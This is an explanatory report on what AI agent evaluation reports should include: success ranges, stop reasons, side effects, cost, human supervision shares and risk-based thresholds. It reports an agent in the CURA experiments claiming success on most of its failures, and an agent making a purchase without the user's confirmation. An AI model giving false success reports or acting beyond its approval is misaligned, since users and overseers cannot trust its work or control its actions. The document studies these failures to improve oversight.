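The form includes who ran the test because evaluators differ in their interests and in what they disclose, according to the Canadian government article *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED). A developer testing its own agent may have good reasons to withhold some tasks, but buyers should know that the developer ran the test.

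The report should give a range for the success rate as well as a percentage. NIST warned in *New Report*, its announcement of a statistical guide, that common ways of analysing benchmark results can misstate their uncertainty. The report should also record separately why each run stopped. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran every task four times and recorded whether each run ended normally separately from whether its result was correct.

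The agent's report to the user needs a separate record too. In the *CURA* experiments, an agent attempted 361 desktop tasks with these results:

| Outcome | Agent claimed success | Agent made no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 267 | 23 |
| Failed | 64 | 7 |

The agent did not report any of its 71 failures. It claimed success in 64 of them. Of the other seven runs, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, almost the same as its overall success rate of 80.3%, so a user who read "done" learned almost nothing about whether the work was correct. The 23 tasks that the agent solved without claiming success also matter, because the user may repeat them.

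The report should list each side effect, because one deleted database matters more than ten misnamed files. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Rabanser et al., 2026) recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as averages. If a tester finds no damage, the report should give the number of runs, so readers can estimate how common damage might still be.

The form measures **time** by wall clock. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that wait for an event and then respond, similarly measures the seconds a simulation runs before the agent responds or times out. A timed-out run then gets the limit as its time, so the form also needs the share of timeouts. If more than a tenth of failed runs time out, the 90th-percentile time for failed runs equals the limit.

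The 90th percentile of failed-run times is the time that the slowest tenth of failures exceed. It is useful for setting a time limit, but estimating it takes more failures than many tests produce. The chance that *n* failed runs all fall below the true 90th percentile is 0.9ⁿ, which drops under 5% only at 29 runs. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would need about 145 tasks to produce 29 failures. If there are fewer than 29 failures, the report should list the individual times.

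**Tokens and cost.** *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) studied agents on one software task and found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, while the median completed run used 81,510. Its cost calculation covers only completed runs, and it reports the cost of failures separately because an average of the two would describe neither. But a buyer has to budget for both. If a report gives separate average costs for successes and failures, readers can also combine them into a cost per completed task, using the formula for expected time to a correct result with costs in place of times. For example, if successes cost $0.50, failures cost $1.20 and the success rate is 75%, a completed task costs $0.90.

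The number of model calls is optional in the report because it is a poor guide when comparing different agents. A developer who reports it should follow *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses, and count every request to a provider, including those made by helper models.

**Human time.** The report should compare people's measured times with and without the agent, because impressions can be wrong. Salman and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Access to early-2025 AI tools, which were much worse than current ones, made the developers 19% slower, although they had expected to be faster.

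### Two agents with different failures

This invented example shows how failure types can change a buyer's choice. In it, a failure that the agent reports takes 5 minutes of the user's time, because the user has to do the task another way. An unnoticed failure takes 30 minutes, because the user discovers it later and has to repair the damage.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | 74% |
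| Self-aware failure | 4% | 22% |
| Oblivious failure | 16% | 4% |
| "Done" reports that are wrong | 16.7% | 5.1% |
| Time lost to admitted failures, per task | 0.2 min | 1.1 min |
| Time lost to unnoticed failures, per task | 4.8 min | 1.2 min |
| Total time lost per task | 5.0 min | 2.3 min |

Agent A succeeds more often but costs its users more than twice as much time. The ranking changes if unnoticed errors are cheap enough. With *x* as the cost of an unnoticed error in minutes, the agents are equal when

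0.2 + 0.16*x* = 1.1 + 0.04*x*

This gives *x* = 7.5 minutes, at which both agents lose 1.4 minutes per task. A is better when *x* is lower. More generally, B is better whenever an unnoticed failure loses more than 1.5 times as much time as an admitted one.

Checking the work can also change the ranking. Suppose that users check every "done" report, and that a check always catches an error, which then takes five minutes to deal with. If a check takes one minute, A takes users 1.96 minutes per task and B takes 2.08, so A is slightly better. If a check takes two minutes, A takes 2.92 minutes per task. B's users would then save time by not checking, and B would take 2.3 minutes, so B is better again. A buyer therefore has to know how long a check takes as well as how each agent fails.

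A modest test could reveal the difference that matters here, which is the 12-point gap in oblivious failures. If each agent had attempted a different set of 100 tasks, that gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so it would probably be real. The six-point gap in success could easily be chance, because its margin would be nearly 12 points.

The agent in the *CURA* experiments was much like Agent A. Under the same assumptions, and counting the seven stopped runs as admitted failures, it would take about 5.4 minutes of its users' time per task.

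### How much supervision an agent needs

Companies rarely have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for deciding which results people should check. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), released by the company Scale AI in September 2026, finds the cheapest form of supervision that lets an agent meet a chosen reliability target. It has four steps:

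1. The tester defines the work, what counts as success, and the target.
2. The agent completes a representative set of cases and states its confidence in each result.
3. On half of the cases, the tester looks for the confidence level that sends the fewest results to a person while still meeting the target with some margin.
4. The tester fixes that level and applies it to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence estimate is at or above the target.

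Splitting the cases matters because a confidence level chosen to suit one set may do worse on another. The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

Reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted results + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent searches a patient's records to decide whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan. Nobody reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed clinicians would get 90% of them right. The main target was 76%.

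Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy without supervision, 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet the target, clinicians had to review 29.6% of cases with Sonnet and 39.2% with GPT-5.4, because Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. If a review takes ten minutes, clinicians would spend about 49 hours per 1,000 cases with Sonnet and 65 with GPT-5.4.

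The difference in review share between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 depends on the target. At 71%, Sonnet needed review for 12.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 for 12.5%, though GPT-5.4 did not qualify. At 80%, Sonnet needed review for 41.6% and GPT-5.4 for 59.2%. A report that gives the review share for only one target can therefore mislead.

The form includes a range for reliability because an estimate can be above the target while its lower end is below it. With only 10.9% of cases going to review, GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but it didn't qualify because the lower end of the estimate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had only five different confidence levels. Its only setting that met the target sent every case to a clinician, which means not using the agent's judgment at all.

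The results also depend heavily on how accurate clinicians are assumed to be. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 76%. They also report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify. This was 66% for GPT-5.5, far below the assumed 90%, but 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which would not have qualified if reviewers were slightly less accurate than assumed.

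About 22% of the runs contained a serious mistake in how the agent reached its answer, sometimes when the answer was right. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review share to about 70%. According to the paper's text, this stricter definition of success made both systems in its main comparison unusable, but its table shows both still qualifying, with review shares of 41.6% for Sonnet and 46.9% for GPT-5.4.

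READY adds a supervision line to the form, which gives the share of work that people must review for each reliability target and how accurate the reviewers must be. The report should still include the count of oblivious failures. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both qualified, but the published figures imply that about 43 of the 264 results accepted from Sonnet without review were wrong (16%), as were about 50 of the 228 from GPT-5.4 (22%). A clinic that relied on the accepted results would have missed those errors.

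The method also needs changes for agents that operate a computer. In these audits, the agent only wrote a report, so a clinician could reject it before anyone acted on it. When an agent makes a payment, a review afterwards may be too late. If the reviewer steps in before the payment, the rest of the run changes, so the tester can't compare different rules on saved runs and needs new runs for each rule, with the approval step in place. Chatrath and colleagues describe this case but leave testing it to future work. They also report supervision only as a share of cases, not in minutes or dollars, so a company would have to measure those itself.

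### Different thresholds for different tasks

The success rate an agent needs depends on the task, because mistakes have different consequences. Xu distinguishes read-only requests, which an agent can carry out with little checking, from actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, which call for extra checks or a person's approval. An action's difficulty is a poor guide to its risk. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple click can be dangerous if it confirms a destructive action.

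A company can set a threshold for the rate of unnoticed errors by dividing the loss it can accept per task by the loss from one such error. This invented example assumes the company can accept an average loss of 10 cents per task. The last column shows how many runs, all without an unnoticed error, a tester would need in order to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the threshold.

| Task | Loss from one unnoticed error | Highest acceptable rate | Error-free runs needed |
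|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a shop's opening hours | $1 | 10% | 30 |
| Rename a folder of files | $20 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Pay an invoice | $500 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

Agent B, with oblivious failures in 4% of runs, would be good enough for opening hours but not for the other two tasks. Agent A, with oblivious failures in 16% of runs, would not be good enough for any of the three.

Most developers won't run 15,000 test payments, so they need to make errors less harmful. If a person approves every payment and catches 95% of the mistakes, the agent's acceptable error rate rises from 0.02% to 0.4%. If the company also limits each payment to $50, and an error can't cost more than that, the acceptable rate rises to 4%, which makes Agent B borderline. The report should then give the results with the approval step and spending limit in place, because the agent alone would not be safe enough.

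Testing should also cover the approval step. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. They also found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, so a report should list payments separately. An average over 95 look-ups and 5 payments would mostly reflect the look-ups.

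Thresholds should also be stricter when nobody reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They compare this with aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that fills in forms doesn't need to meet that standard, but its limit should also depend on how much harm a failure would cause.

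Looking up a fact can be risky. A wrong opening time wastes a trip, while a wrong medicine dose could injure someone. The threshold should depend on what the user will do with the answer.

### Objections to fuller reports

Run times vary with the network and the load on the provider's servers, so two testers can get different results for the same agent. Testers can make comparisons fairer by alternating the agents' runs on the same connection during the same hours. They can also report working time, which leaves out waits for busy servers. But users experience the variation too, so a report shouldn't remove it altogether. Rabanser and colleagues measure variation across repeated runs by dividing the standard deviation of the time, cost or number of calls by the average. If five runs take 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 minutes, the average is 4 minutes and the standard deviation is about 3 minutes, or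 76% of the average.

Prices change even faster than run times. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, treats cost figures cautiously because few developers publish them and because they depend on assumptions about prices and caching. A report can give token counts along with a dated price list, so that readers can apply current prices to the same runs. Token counts alone aren't enough because, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, they aren't comparable between models or providers.

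Some failure labels require much more judgment than others. In the same audit, two AI judges agreed fairly well on whether a recorded failure was genuine (a kappa of 0.71) but much less on its cause, so the form makes causes optional. Even the verdicts were difficult for people in the harder cases, where two groups of reviewers agreed on 86% of them (a kappa of 0.59). Two reviewers should therefore check a sample of runs, and the report should state how often they agreed.

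It is usually easy to tell whether the agent admitted a failure, but some messages are ambiguous, such as "The form is complete, but I couldn't confirm the booking." A report can call a failure self-aware if the message would lead a reasonable user to check the part that went wrong. Ambiguous messages may be uncommon, since 61 of the 64 false claims of success in the *CURA* experiments did not mention any obstacle.

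Giving up early can make an agent's failure times look better. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks in 3 minutes each and fails the other 40 after 6 minutes each. A new version gives up after 1 minute on 50 tasks, including 10 that the old version completed, and still completes the other 50 in 3 minutes each. Its failures are now six times as fast, and its total running time per completed task falls from 7 minutes to 4, even though it completes fewer tasks. The success rate and the completion curve show the drop from 60 completed tasks to 50.

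An agent that gives up early can still be the better choice for someone waiting at the screen. If the user has to do every failed task by hand, the new version saves time overall only when that takes less than 22 minutes per task. A report that includes both the success rate and the failure times lets users work out which version is faster for their own tasks.

Fuller reports also cost money. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination of task, model and harness only once to limit the cost. Even so, ten models, seven harnesses and 300 tasks could mean 21,000 runs. A developer about to release a product usually has only one model and one harness to test, so it needs far fewer runs. The harness can record times, tokens and stop reasons at almost no extra cost.

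A reasonable plan would be to run 150 tasks once and then repeat 30 of them four more times, for 270 runs. This would cost about $143 at the $0.53 per task that GPT-6 Astra cost on short desktop tasks, or about $4,200 at the $15.70 per task that Simular reported for its agent on OSWorld 2.0. If a quarter of the runs failed and each took ten minutes to review, reviewing them would take about 11 hours. Checking the successful runs would take more time if a script couldn't do it. A smaller test would be enough for an agent that only looks up opening hours.

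The hardest objection to answer is that a new model may replace the tested one within months. A report can still be useful if it says which changes would make it out of date. Chatrath and colleagues give rules for what to redo after each kind of change. If only the reliability target or the cost of reviewers changes, the tester can recalculate the results from saved records. If the definition of success changes, the tester can regrade the saved runs, as long as they contain the necessary evidence. If the model, harness, tools or type of work changes, the agent has to do the tasks again.

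Websites can change without the developer's knowledge, so it makes sense to rerun a small set of tasks regularly after release. If a shop redesigns its checkout page, last month's results for buying from that shop may no longer apply, even if the agent hasn't changed.
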